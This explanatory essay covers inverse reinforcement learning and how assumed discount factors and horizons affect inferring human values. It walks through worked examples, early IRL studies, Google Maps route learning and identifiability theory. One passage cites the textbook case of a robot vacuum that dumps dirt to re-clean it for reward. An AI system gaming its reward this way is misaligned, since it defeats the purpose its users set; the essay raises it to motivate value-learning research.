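# Fixed horizons and discount factors when inferring long-term human values

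## Reward, discounting and horizon: the three quantities

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. A reward function gives each state or action a numerical score that represents what the agent wants. Economists came to much the same problem separately. They call it dynamic discrete choice and use it to estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together.

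Roboticists took up IRL because many tasks, such as cleaning a table, have no obvious reward function to write down. Russell and others have proposed that AI systems use it for a much larger task, learning human values from human behaviour. An agent's behaviour depends on its reward function and on how it weighs rewards that arrive at different times. Two more quantities govern that weighing. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. An engineer who sets a robot a short task can choose both numbers, but someone observing a human life is given neither.

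### A student and an exam

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on what goes wrong when IRL uses a mistaken model of the agent, mention someone who studies every night to do well on a test. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that this student has two possible *actions* each evening, "study" and "go out". The *state* is the number of days left until the exam and the number of chapters she has learned so far. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each next state. Either action leaves her with one day fewer, but going out adds no new chapter, while studying adds one with probability one half. The *reward* is 10 for an evening out, 0 for an evening of study, and 50 on exam day for every chapter learned. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about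 the past that still matters.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, for instance "study whenever the exam is less than two weeks away". Each evening of study costs her 10 units tonight and brings in 25 on average on exam day. Whether that is a good trade depends on how she adds up rewards over time. If she discounts, she maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

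where r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on without end. If she instead has a finite horizon of H steps and does not discount, she maximises the plain sum r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H and ignores whatever comes later. The cut-off can be a fixed date, or it can move along with her, as it does for a person who always looks two weeks ahead.

The *value* of a state is the total she can expect from it if she acts well from then on. For the discounted sum, value obeys the Bellman equation:

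V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state, under the action that makes this total largest. The finite-horizon version drops γ and counts down the remaining steps, with a value of zero once none are left.

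Under the equation, the student studies d days before the exam if 25γᵈ is more than 10. At γ = 0.99 a day she starts 91 days before the exam, and at 0.95 she starts 17 days before it. With a moving horizon of H days and no discounting, she starts when the exam comes within H days, and before that no reward on exam day, however large, would make her study.

Discounting does not always affect behaviour. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that when an episode, meaning one run of a task from start to end, has a fixed length and gives a reward only at the end, the discount factor does not change which policy is best. Every policy's reward is multiplied by the same factor. If the episode can end early, discounting favours policies that succeed sooner. If evenings out were worth nothing to the student, she would study every evening at any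 γ above zero, so her diary would contain no information about γ. That information comes from choices that give up something now for something later, or that change when a reward arrives.

### From behaviour back to reward

Planning computes a policy from the reward, discounting and transitions, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from a policy. In the usual set-up, as Steinhardt and Evans describe it, the observer knows the whole decision process except the reward, and also knows either the horizon or the discount rate. Rawat and Rust report that economists also often treat the discount factor as known.

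Real people are also less regular than the comparison above. A student who starts 17 days before the exam will still skip some evenings, and a model in which she always takes the best action would give those evenings a probability of zero. Most work therefore assumes softmax choice, in which better actions are more likely and the probabilities rise exponentially with value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

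Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing by the same rule afterwards, and σ sets the amount of noise. With γ = 0.99 and the exam 30 days off, studying is worth about 8.5 units more to the student than going out. At σ = 5 she studies on about 85% of such evenings, and at σ = 20 on about 60%. Her chance of picking the better action rises towards 100% as σ approaches zero and falls towards 50% as σ grows.

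Economists can explain this randomness without assuming that the student is careless. In Rawat and Rust's account, she knows about things that the observer does not, such as a headache or an invitation, and chooses the best action given them, so her choices look random only to the observer. If those unseen influences follow the extreme value distribution, the softmax formula gives her choice probabilities exactly. Machine-learning researchers usually reach the same formula by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward.

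On either reading, we can infer from the frequencies in her diary how much more she values studying than going out, in units of σ, but not how much of that difference comes from tonight's reward and how much from discounted future rewards. Even if we know γ, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Multiplying by γ once per step is exponential discounting. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the form to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Economists usually write it with a discount rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a yearly γ of 0.97 is a rate of about 3.1%. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises a sum of this kind. The form caught on anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute largely to its simplicity and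 its resemblance to the familiar formula for compound interest.

Under exponential discounting, the relative weight of two future rewards depends only on the time between them, so it stays the same as both draw nearer. This is not true of hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls at first.

Suppose k = 0.1 a day and the student is deciding how to spend an evening 30 days before the exam. When that evening arrives, going out is worth 10 and studying is worth 25/(1 + 3), or 6.25, so she goes out. Two weeks earlier, going out that evening was worth 10/2.4, about 4.2, and studying was worth 25/5.4, about 4.6, so she intended to study. Her preference flips ten days before the evening, although she has learned nothing new. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people who discount in this way have good reason to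 mistrust their future selves, a problem that standard expected utility theory leaves out.

The reversal happens because the discount curve restarts every day. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attaches the weights to calendar dates instead, so a reward on a given date keeps the same weight whatever today's date is, and the agent never reverses its preferences. If the weights depend on how far away a reward is from today, only exponential discounting is consistent over time, a result that *General Discounting versus Average Reward* credits in part to work from the 1950s.

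### Discounting as a chance of ending

Frederick and colleagues distinguish time preference, which is wanting good things sooner for its own sake, from time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence. One such reason is that the later consequence may never come. Suppose the student does not discount at all, but each day there is a 3% chance that the university cancels her course and everything that was to follow from it. She collects a reward t days away only if the course survives t days, and the probability of that is 0.97ᵗ. Her expected total is therefore

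r₀ + 0.97r₁ + 0.97²r₂ + …

which is exactly the discounted sum with γ = 0.97. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the general result: a constant chance 1 − γ of ending at each step is equivalent to a discount factor of γ.

The two sources of discounting also multiply. A student with a pure time preference of 0.98 a day and a 1% daily risk of cancellation behaves like one with a γ of about 0.97 and no risk, and an observer can't tell the two apart from their choices alone. Writers on saving saw the connection between risk and discounting long before anyone wrote the formula. Frederick and colleagues quote the economist John Rae, who wrote in 1834 that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals" and observed that people in dangerous trades and unhealthy climates save little.

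The equivalence is exact only when the chance of ending is constant. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a single γ may be inaccurate where the ending depends on the state or on the agent's own actions, and for a human life it depends on both. The risk of death rises with age, and people alter it by smoking or by driving carefully. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) includes a derivation for someone who believes the risk is constant but does not know its size. If their uncertainty follows a gamma distribution, averaging over it gives a hyperbolic curve, which in the simplest case is exactly 1/(1 + kt). This person's preferences need not reverse, because each day survived is evidence that the risk is low, and updating on that evidence leaves the relative weights of later dates unchanged. A hyperbolic curve measured on a single day could therefore come from prudence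 about an unknown risk or from a bias toward immediate rewards.

### The effective horizon

Discounting sets a horizon in practice, even though the sum never stops. If the process ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Researchers call this number the effective horizon. For this reason *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) classes the discounted problem as a finite-horizon one that people often mistake for an infinite one.

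The figure is a loose rule of thumb. With γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight still lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. For exponential discounting this is log ε / log γ, rounded up, so with γ = 0.99 an observer who wants to capture 95% of the agent's total weight has to look 299 steps ahead.

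Reinforcement-learning researchers often use a discount factor γ only because it is convenient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the infinite sum stays finite and the standard methods for solving the Bellman equation converge. Researchers can instead maximise the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. Someone designing a machine can choose between these approaches, but someone who assumes a value of γ when inferring a person's values is making a claim about how that person discounts the future, and that claim can be false.

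### The length of a step

The meaning of a given γ depends on how long a step lasts. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) notes that the ordinary decision process has "no notion of physical time", so a step may be a tenth of a second or a year. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) give the conversion in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*. If γ is the discount for one unit of time, the discount for a step of length δ is γ^δ, and the effective horizon in real time is δ/(1 − γ^δ).

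| Step | γ per step | Effective horizon | Weight left on a later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 second | 0.99 | 10 seconds | 0.24% after one minute |
| 1 day | 0.99 | 100 days | 2.6% after one year |
| 1 hour | 0.999998 | about 56 years | 70% after 20 years |
| 1 year | 0.97 | about 33 years | 40% after 30 years |

A γ of 0.99 is high enough for a robot arm that makes ten decisions a second and has a few seconds to pick up a cup. Applied once a day to a person, it gives almost no weight to anything a year away, such as the degree the student is working towards. The hourly row comes from *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which uses the example of an industrial plant with a 70% chance of running for 20 years. The yearly row is in the range one might expect for somebody saving for a pension. Discounting at that same yearly rate in steps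 of a tenth of a second would require a γ of about 0.9999999999.

If γ stays fixed while the time step changes, the agent's effective horizon changes too. For a controller with γ = 0.99, going from 10 decisions a second to 50 cuts the horizon from ten seconds to two. Tallec and colleagues point out that such an agent becomes more and more short-sighted as the steps shrink. Engineers can avoid this by first choosing the window in units of time rather than steps, then calculating γ from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026), on the control of an experimental type of engine, sets γ to one minus the step length divided by the window, so decisions every 10 time units with a window of 100 give γ = 0.9. This works because the engineers know how quickly the engine responds, whereas someone observing a person has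 to infer the window along with other things.

### Three students, one diary

Suppose an observer reads the diaries of three students, Anna, Ben and Carla. All three went out every evening until the exam was 17 days away, then studied every evening. Anna gains 25 units on exam day from each evening of study, discounts by a factor of 0.95 a day, and has no limit on how far ahead she looks. Ben gains the same 25 units and does not discount, but never looks more than 17 days ahead. Carla discounts by a factor of 0.97 a day and also has no limit on how far ahead she looks, but she cares less about the exam and gains only 17 units from each evening of study.

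A tutor who wanted to help them would need to tell them apart. Carla is spending her evenings about as she should by her own standards. Ben is giving up marks that he would gladly have worked for if he had looked further ahead. Whether Anna is making a mistake depends on what her discount factor of 0.95 represents, which might be impatience or a real fear that the exam will never take place. Because their diaries are identical, anyone who infers values from behaviour has to work out whether a given act is explained by what the person wants, how steeply they discount, or how far ahead they look.

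## What the published studies fixed in advance, and what changed when the target became human values

Early IRL researchers chose the discount factor themselves or knew when the task would end. They mostly wanted a machine that could do the task as well as the person who demonstrated it, so they did not have to tell Anna, Ben and Carla apart.

### Settings in the early studies

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell set out to characterise every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. Songhwai Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes through the derivation. The reward depends only on the state, so the agent collects the same reward now whichever action it takes, and one action can beat another only through what follows. Call the action that the agent takes in each state a₁. Its policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every other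 action a,

Σ p(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V is the value of carrying on with the observed policy, V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′). We therefore need γ before we can test any candidate reward function. Someone who passes up a prize worth y at the next step for a prize worth x one step later shows only that γx is at least y. At γ = 0.9 that makes x at least 1.1 times y, and at γ = 0.5 at least twice y. Ng and Russell took γ as part of the problem. They worried instead about the many reward functions that pass the test at a known γ, including one that is zero everywhere, and added heuristics that favour the reward under which the observed policy most clearly beats its rivals.

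In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) ran their method on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, with rewards in a few regions hidden from the algorithm. They set the discount factor γ to 0.99 so that the horizon would be roughly the size of the grid. They also used γ to decide how long each run should be, cutting it off once the remaining steps could add no more than a chosen error to its discounted totals. For an error of 0.1, when the largest possible total is 100, the cutoff comes after 688 steps.

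Abbeel and Ng also built a highway driving simulator. One of them drove in it for two minutes in each of five styles, from a "nice" style that avoided collisions to a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. At ten steps a second, each demonstration was 1,200 steps long. They give no γ for this experiment, but the shares of time they report for the human driver in each lane are all multiples of 1/1200, which suggests that they took plain averages over the two minutes, without discounting.

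Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the single best guess at the reward with a probability distribution over reward functions, which they updated on each recorded action. They too treated γ as given, and reported no value for it. They tested the method on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two simulated agents. One had learned a near-optimal policy by trial and error. The other maximised its total reward over the next k steps, with k "slightly below the horizon time". The algorithm assumed an agent that discounts and has no cut-off, so its model of the second agent was wrong, but it still came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This was an early test of a wrong horizon, though a mild one, because the cut-off was only just short of the paper's horizon time.

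In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh to learn which roads they preferred. The data covered 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Each of some 300,000 road segments was a state. The cost of a route was the plain sum of the costs of its segments, and the destination was a state in which the driver could stay forever at no further cost. The GPS traces ran on from one journey to the next, so the researchers cut them wherever a car had stopped for longer than a set time. This gave about 13,000 trips, which works out at some 14 minutes each on average. They then discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy.

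| Study | Task | One demonstration | Discount or end | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* | Simple test problems | The whole policy, or a finite set of runs | γ, given with the problem | The researchers |
| Abbeel and Ng, grid | Collecting rewards on a 128 × 128 grid | A simulated run, cut off at a length that depends on γ | γ = 0.99 | The researchers, to suit the grid |
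| Abbeel and Ng, driving | Five driving styles in a simulator | 2 minutes, 1,200 steps | No γ stated; the run stops after 2 minutes | The researchers |
| Ramachandran and Amir | Random decision problems and adventure games | Simulated runs, length not stated | γ, given with the problem, value not stated | The researchers |
| Ziebart and colleagues | Choosing taxi routes | One trip, about 14 minutes on average | No discount; ends at the destination | The researchers, who cut the traces at stops |

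### Copying a driver and knowing what the driver wants

Abbeel and Ng stated explicitly that their goal was performance. They describe each state by a list of features, such as which lane the car is in, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The value of a policy is then a sum, with the same weights, of the features' discounted totals over a run. Two policies with nearly equal totals therefore have nearly equal value for any weights that are not too large.

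Because of this, the algorithm doesn't need to find the right weights. It looks for a reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far by as wide a margin as possible, computes the best policy for that reward, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Some mixture of the policies then matches the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng prove that such a mixture does almost as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, but they add that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

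Their driving results illustrate the difference. The "nice" driver was supposed to prefer the right lane to the middle, and the middle to the left. The learned weights were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, so they showed almost no preference for the middle over the left. The learned policy still spent 23% of its time in the middle lane and 9% in the left, compared with 20% and 13% for the human driver. These results would satisfy someone who wanted a car that drives in this style, but they reveal little about how much the driver minded the left lane.

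The guarantee also holds only for the γ used to compute the totals. With a daily γ of 0.95, one unit of a feature today counts about the same as two units in 14 days (1 versus 0.98). If the expert's γ is really 0.99, the later units count for 1.74, and a policy that seemed to match the expert may fall well short. This did not matter on the grid, because Abbeel and Ng gave the expert and the learner the same γ and used it to score both.

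Discounting hardly matters in the taxi study because the trips are so short. For a person who discounts the future by 3% a year, the first and last minutes of a 14-minute trip differ in weight by less than one part in a million. Ending the calculation at the destination is nearly as safe, because every route under comparison leads to the same place. What the driver expects to do after arriving is therefore much the same for all of them and drops out of the comparison.

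Time is the exception, because a faster route leaves more of the shift for other fares. The model can represent that benefit only as a higher cost for slow roads and awkward turns, so part of what Ziebart and colleagues call the cost of driving may be the value of whatever the driver does next. This doesn't affect route prediction as long as the drivers and their working conditions stay the same. On routes it had not seen, the method reproduced 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route.

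Most researchers have kept to the early practice of assuming a known discount factor or horizon. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite 17 works that do so, and propose learning it together with the reward. They also show that a wrong value can be useful when demonstrations are few. If the expert's γ is 0.99 and the algorithm uses 0.95, the shorter horizon leaves the algorithm fewer policies to choose from, so it is less likely to overfit a small set of demonstrations. In their bound on the loss of performance, the part that comes from scarce data is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², apart from a term for the number of possible policies, so it falls at least 25-fold. But the bound also gains a term equal to the largest possible reward times the difference between the two effective horizons, here 100 minus 20 steps.

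Xu and colleagues measure the loss by how well the learned policy performs under the expert's true reward and true discount. They choose γ by cross-validation, testing how well the result predicts demonstrations held back from training. This is a sensible way to copy an expert, but it gives a biased estimate of how patient someone is. With little data, the best γ for copying tends to be lower than the person's own, so a patient person with a short record would look impatient.

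### Routes for the whole world

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the taxi approach to the world's road network, with 200 million states, 110 million recorded trips and up to 360 million parameters, most of which are separate rewards for single road segments. Routes planned with the learned rewards exactly matched the traveller's route on 49.6% of car trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a hand-tuned model based on travel time, with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The relative gain was about 16% for cars and 24% for mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in some cities.

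Despite the scale, each demonstration is one trip to one known destination, with no discounting. The trips come from people who were using the app to navigate, so they had already given Google their destination. The researchers also removed trips that were unusually long or contained loops.

Omitting the discount also helped Google's researchers with the computation. To save memory, they merged road segments wherever a driver had no choice but to continue from one to the next. Without discounting, the cost of a merged segment is the sum of the two original costs, and route totals don't change if costs are linear in the road features. If a discount factor γ were applied at every segment, merging two segments would bring everything after them one step closer and so increase its weight. The researchers note that their compression would need a further approximation for discounted problems. The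 way a map is divided into segments should not affect the preferences inferred from drivers' routes, and in this study it hardly affected them.

The researchers do vary a number H, which they call a horizon. For the first H steps, their model lets the traveller choose with some randomness among all the routes ahead, and beyond that it assumes the single best path to the destination. Costs after step H still count in full, so H describes how the traveller compares routes, not how far ahead the traveller cares. With H set to 10, the model produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than Ziebart and colleagues' method. The researchers offer the hypothesis that people plan in this mixed way, but they would need other evidence to support it, because an approximation can predict well without resembling how drivers think.

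*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives an example from Nottingham. A road was marked as private on the map because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed, and the hand-tuned model sent people on a long and narrow detour. The new model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. This works for route-finding, but interpreting the reward as a preference would imply that drivers in Nottingham enjoy passing through the gate. If the map were corrected and the learned reward kept, the model would start to favour the road for no reason. The paper acknowledges that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

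### From robots to human values

Russell already had more than robots in mind when he defined the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), two years before his paper with Ng. As Ramachandran and Amir quote the definition, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. This list includes neither a discount factor nor a horizon. Ramachandran and Amir's version introduces them with the Markov decision process, which it defines as including a discount factor, γ.

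*Learning agents for uncertain environments* cites the economists John Rust and Thomas Sargent, as well as studies of animal learning. Ng and Russell say their algorithms could be used to teach skills to machines and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Russell also saw early on that the problem has no unique answer, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out. Researchers were therefore already interested in living agents, so this was not a case of roboticists building a tool for short tasks that others later applied to people by mistake. The experiments concentrated on machines, where success was easier to define and measure.

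AI safety researchers took up the broader aim of inferring human values because these seem even harder to state directly than a reward for good driving. In a well-known textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt gets the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A machine that learned the purpose of cleaning from its owner's behaviour would not make this mistake.

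In 2016 a Berkeley group that included Russell published a version of the idea called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to pay attention to what it is shown. The formal definition hides the reward parameters from the robot but includes a single discount factor γ in the rules for both players, so the robot already knows how the person weighs the future.

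Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) goes further. It proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them mainly from what people do. These preferences cover everything a person might care about, however far off, so a designer may not set a horizon beyond which outcomes stop counting. But the machine must then also learn from behaviour how much weight people give to next week relative to thirty years from now, which the researchers had always supplied in the experiments described above.

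Some work from this period also changed what counts as a demonstration. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn something about their preferences just from the state of a room. This lets the robot learn from effort that nobody recorded. It also adds an unknown, because how much the robot can infer from an orderly room depends on how long the owner has had to arrange it.

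*IRL in General Environments*, a forum proposal, says that the eventual aim of IRL is to understand human goals, but that typical algorithms assume a world with finitely many states and often do not specify how raw observations become a record of actions. One reply objected that this sounded like a dig at the work of CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI that Russell founded at Berkeley. Steinhardt and Evans left the horizon and the discount out of their notation for simplicity.

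Abbeel and Ng noted the gap between their experiments and human values. In a footnote, they suggested that a driver's true reward function is perhaps "personal happiness", and wrote that the practical problem is to express happiness as a function of the states in the model. They solved a smaller problem, with features such as lanes and collisions, and did not claim that its solution explained what makes drivers happy.

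### What a life does not supply

Abbeel and Ng could restart their simulator as often as they liked. Their theorem measures the data the method needs in separate runs, each from a fresh starting state. For the grid with its 64 features, a permitted error of a tenth of the largest possible total, and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 runs. This is a cautious upper limit, and in practice a few runs were enough to come close to the expert. A person's life, however, is a single run that can't be restarted to see what else they might have done.

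There are two ways round this, and both require further assumptions. One is to pool data from many people, as Ziebart and colleagues did when they estimated one set of preferences for all 25 drivers. Taxi drivers may well agree about left turns, but people are much less likely to agree about religion, children or the importance of money, and pooling would also require them to share a discount factor. The other way is to treat every action in one person's record as separate evidence, as Ramachandran and Amir do by assuming that the agent's policy never changes. But people learn and change their minds about what matters, so a record long enough to contain many important decisions will probably cover more than one policy.

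A life also has no agreed point at which to stop counting. A taxi trip can end at the destination because all the routes being compared lead there. When a student chooses between two degrees, or a couple decide whether to have a child, the options lead to different futures, which is usually why the decision matters to them. An observer who ends the record on graduation day assigns zero value to everything either degree makes possible later, and must then explain the student's work as a taste for studying or for good marks.

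In the grid experiment, the size of the grid determined γ, and γ determined the length of the recordings. For a person, we would have to infer γ from the recordings. Even if we knew γ, Abbeel and Ng's rule for cutting off a run would be of little use. On the grid, an error of 0.1 out of a possible 100 is one part in a thousand. The same precision for someone with a γ of 0.97 a year would require a 227-year record.

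Human behavior also has no natural time step. The steps were tenths of a second in the simulator and road segments in the road network, and in both cases the same kind of decision recurred. A person decides within seconds whether to answer the phone but may take years to decide whether to leave a job. The observer has to choose how to divide a record of such decisions into steps, and the meaning of any discount factor γ depends on that choice.

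Finally, a system that learns someone's values is supposed to use them in situations the person has not yet met. Ramachandran and Amir left open how robust a learned reward would be if the learner's world worked differently from the expert's. Google's researchers saw a small version of this problem when models trained on one region's trips were less accurate in other regions, which they attributed to local preferences. Given faults like the one in Nottingham, each model may also contain corrections that fit only one map.

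Anna, Ben and Carla show how a mistake about discounting can stay hidden until the situation changes. All three start to study 17 days before an ordinary exam. Suppose that for a final exam, each evening of study is worth five times as much, 125 units for Anna and Ben and 85 for Carla, while an evening out is still worth 10. Anna now starts 49 days ahead and Carla 70. Ben, who never looks more than 17 days ahead, still starts at 17. A tutor who mistook Carla for Anna would predict her behaviour correctly at every ordinary exam, but would plan for her to start revising 49 days before the final exam, three weeks later than she would want.

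## Theory: why behaviour alone does not separate the three

The problem with Anna, Ben and Carla already arises in a single choice. Suppose a person can take 4 units of reward now or wait ten steps for a prize. We watch them choose many times, and they wait half the time. Under softmax choice, this means that the two options are worth the same to them, whatever the noise σ. If the prize is worth R units when it arrives and they discount by γ per step, then

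γ¹⁰R = 4

The single equation has two unknowns, the person's patience and how much they value the prize, so it cannot determine both. A very patient person who values the prize little can behave just like an impatient person who values it highly. The table gives four of the pairs that fit.

| Worth of the prize on arrival, R | Discount factor, γ | Present worth of the same prize in 20 steps | How often they would wait 20 steps (σ = 1) |
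|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.978 | 3.2 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.912 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 40 | 0.794 | 0.4 | 3% |

A person who looks fewer than ten steps ahead can behave this way too. The prize then doesn't affect their decision, so the waiting itself has to be worth 4 units to them, perhaps because they find it restful.

If we know γ, we can work out R, as IRL researchers usually do. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* also covers the opposite case, in which the observer knows the reward and fits a discount function to the moments when a person switches actions. If we know neither, we need to see another choice.

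Suppose we now offer 4 units against the same prize after 20 steps. Since γ¹⁰ is 4/R, the prize is worth γ²⁰R = 16/R at the time of choosing. The right-hand column shows how often each person would wait. Someone who waits 31% of the time values the prize at 5 and has a γ of about 0.978.

This conclusion assumes that the prize is worth as much after 20 steps as after ten, which economists would call an exclusion restriction. That is reasonable for money but less so for a degree, since a degree at 45 leads to a different career from one at 25. We also assumed a value for σ. Someone with R = 10 and σ = 3 also waits 31% of the time, so we would need a further choice to measure the noise, such as one between 4 units now and 5 units now.

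We also assumed exponential discounting. Someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.15 and values the prize at 10 finds it worth 4 at ten steps and 2.5 at twenty. An exponential discounter with R = 6.4 and a γ of about 0.954 assigns it the same values at those delays. An observer who wrongly assumed exponential discounting would therefore undervalue the prize by more than a third, yet their model would fit the choices at both delays perfectly. At a 30-step delay the two people's choices differ only slightly, since at σ = 1 the hyperbolic discounter waits 10% of the time and the exponential one 8%.

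The short-sighted person who enjoys waiting is still hard to tell apart from the perfectly patient person with R = 4. Ten steps and twenty are both beyond the short-sighted person's horizon, so they wait half the time in either case, as the patient person does. Longer delays will never separate the two, but doubling the prize will. At σ = 1, the patient person then waits 98% of the time, while the short-sighted person still waits half the time.

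### More unknowns than observations

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, given a correct behavioural model (the assumed rule by which reward, discounting and horizon produce behaviour). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that one person's softmax policy does not identify their reward, even when we know γ and σ. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy gives k probabilities in each state, but they add up to one, so any k − 1 of them determine the last. The policy therefore provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, n fewer than we need to determine the reward.

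In the last 30 evenings before the student's exam, the days left and the chapters learned make 465 possible states. Each state has two actions, so there are 930 rewards to infer from 465 choice probabilities, one per state. Her diary provides even less information, because it covers only 30 of these states, once each.

We would learn still less from someone who never chose the worse action. Their behaviour would show which action is best in each state but not by how much. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that multiplying such a person's rewards by any positive number would not change their behaviour. Softmax choice is more informative because people pick the worse action less often when the gap in value is larger.

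### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a large family of changes to the reward that leave behaviour as it was. They wanted to help machines learn faster by rewarding them for progress, without teaching them to do something else instead. Their method is called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole run, the additions come to

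[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every plan that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so the best plan is still the best. Softmax probabilities don't change either, because the value of every action in a state s falls by the same Φ(s). If the run ends, Φ has to be zero after the end. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best plan when nothing is known about the environment.

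Potential shaping can turn a long-term goal into a short-term pleasure. The student gets 50 units on exam day for each chapter she has learned. Let the potential Φ be 50γᵈ times the number of chapters learned so far, where d is the number of days left. Shaping then adds 50γᵈ on an evening when she learns a chapter and nothing on other evenings. On exam day it subtracts 50 per chapter, which exactly cancels the exam reward.

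The new reward function describes a student who doesn't care about the exam. She enjoys learning a chapter, and enjoys it more as the date approaches. With γ = 0.95, a new chapter gives her 11 units of pleasure 30 days before the exam, 21 units at 17 days and 30 units at ten days. She learns a new chapter on half of the evenings she studies, so she starts 17 days ahead, just as before. If the university cancelled the exam, she would carry on studying, but the student who wanted good marks would stop.

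The pleasures in this example were calculated with γ = 0.95, so the different motives produce the same behaviour only at that discount factor. If the student became more patient, with γ = 0.99, caring about the exam would make her start 91 days ahead, while enjoying learning would still make her start 17 days ahead.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this. They treat hyperbolic discounting, and a horizon beyond which nothing counts, as further ways of weighting the future. If two weightings give the next step different weights, then in nearly every environment whose episodes must end, any reward function has a counterpart that gives the same behaviour under one weighting and different behaviour under the other. This theorem doesn't apply to two people who look five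 and fifteen steps ahead, because they give the next step the same weight. For such pairs, Skalse and Abate prove only that such counterparts exist in some environment, provided it has enough states for the difference in horizon to matter.

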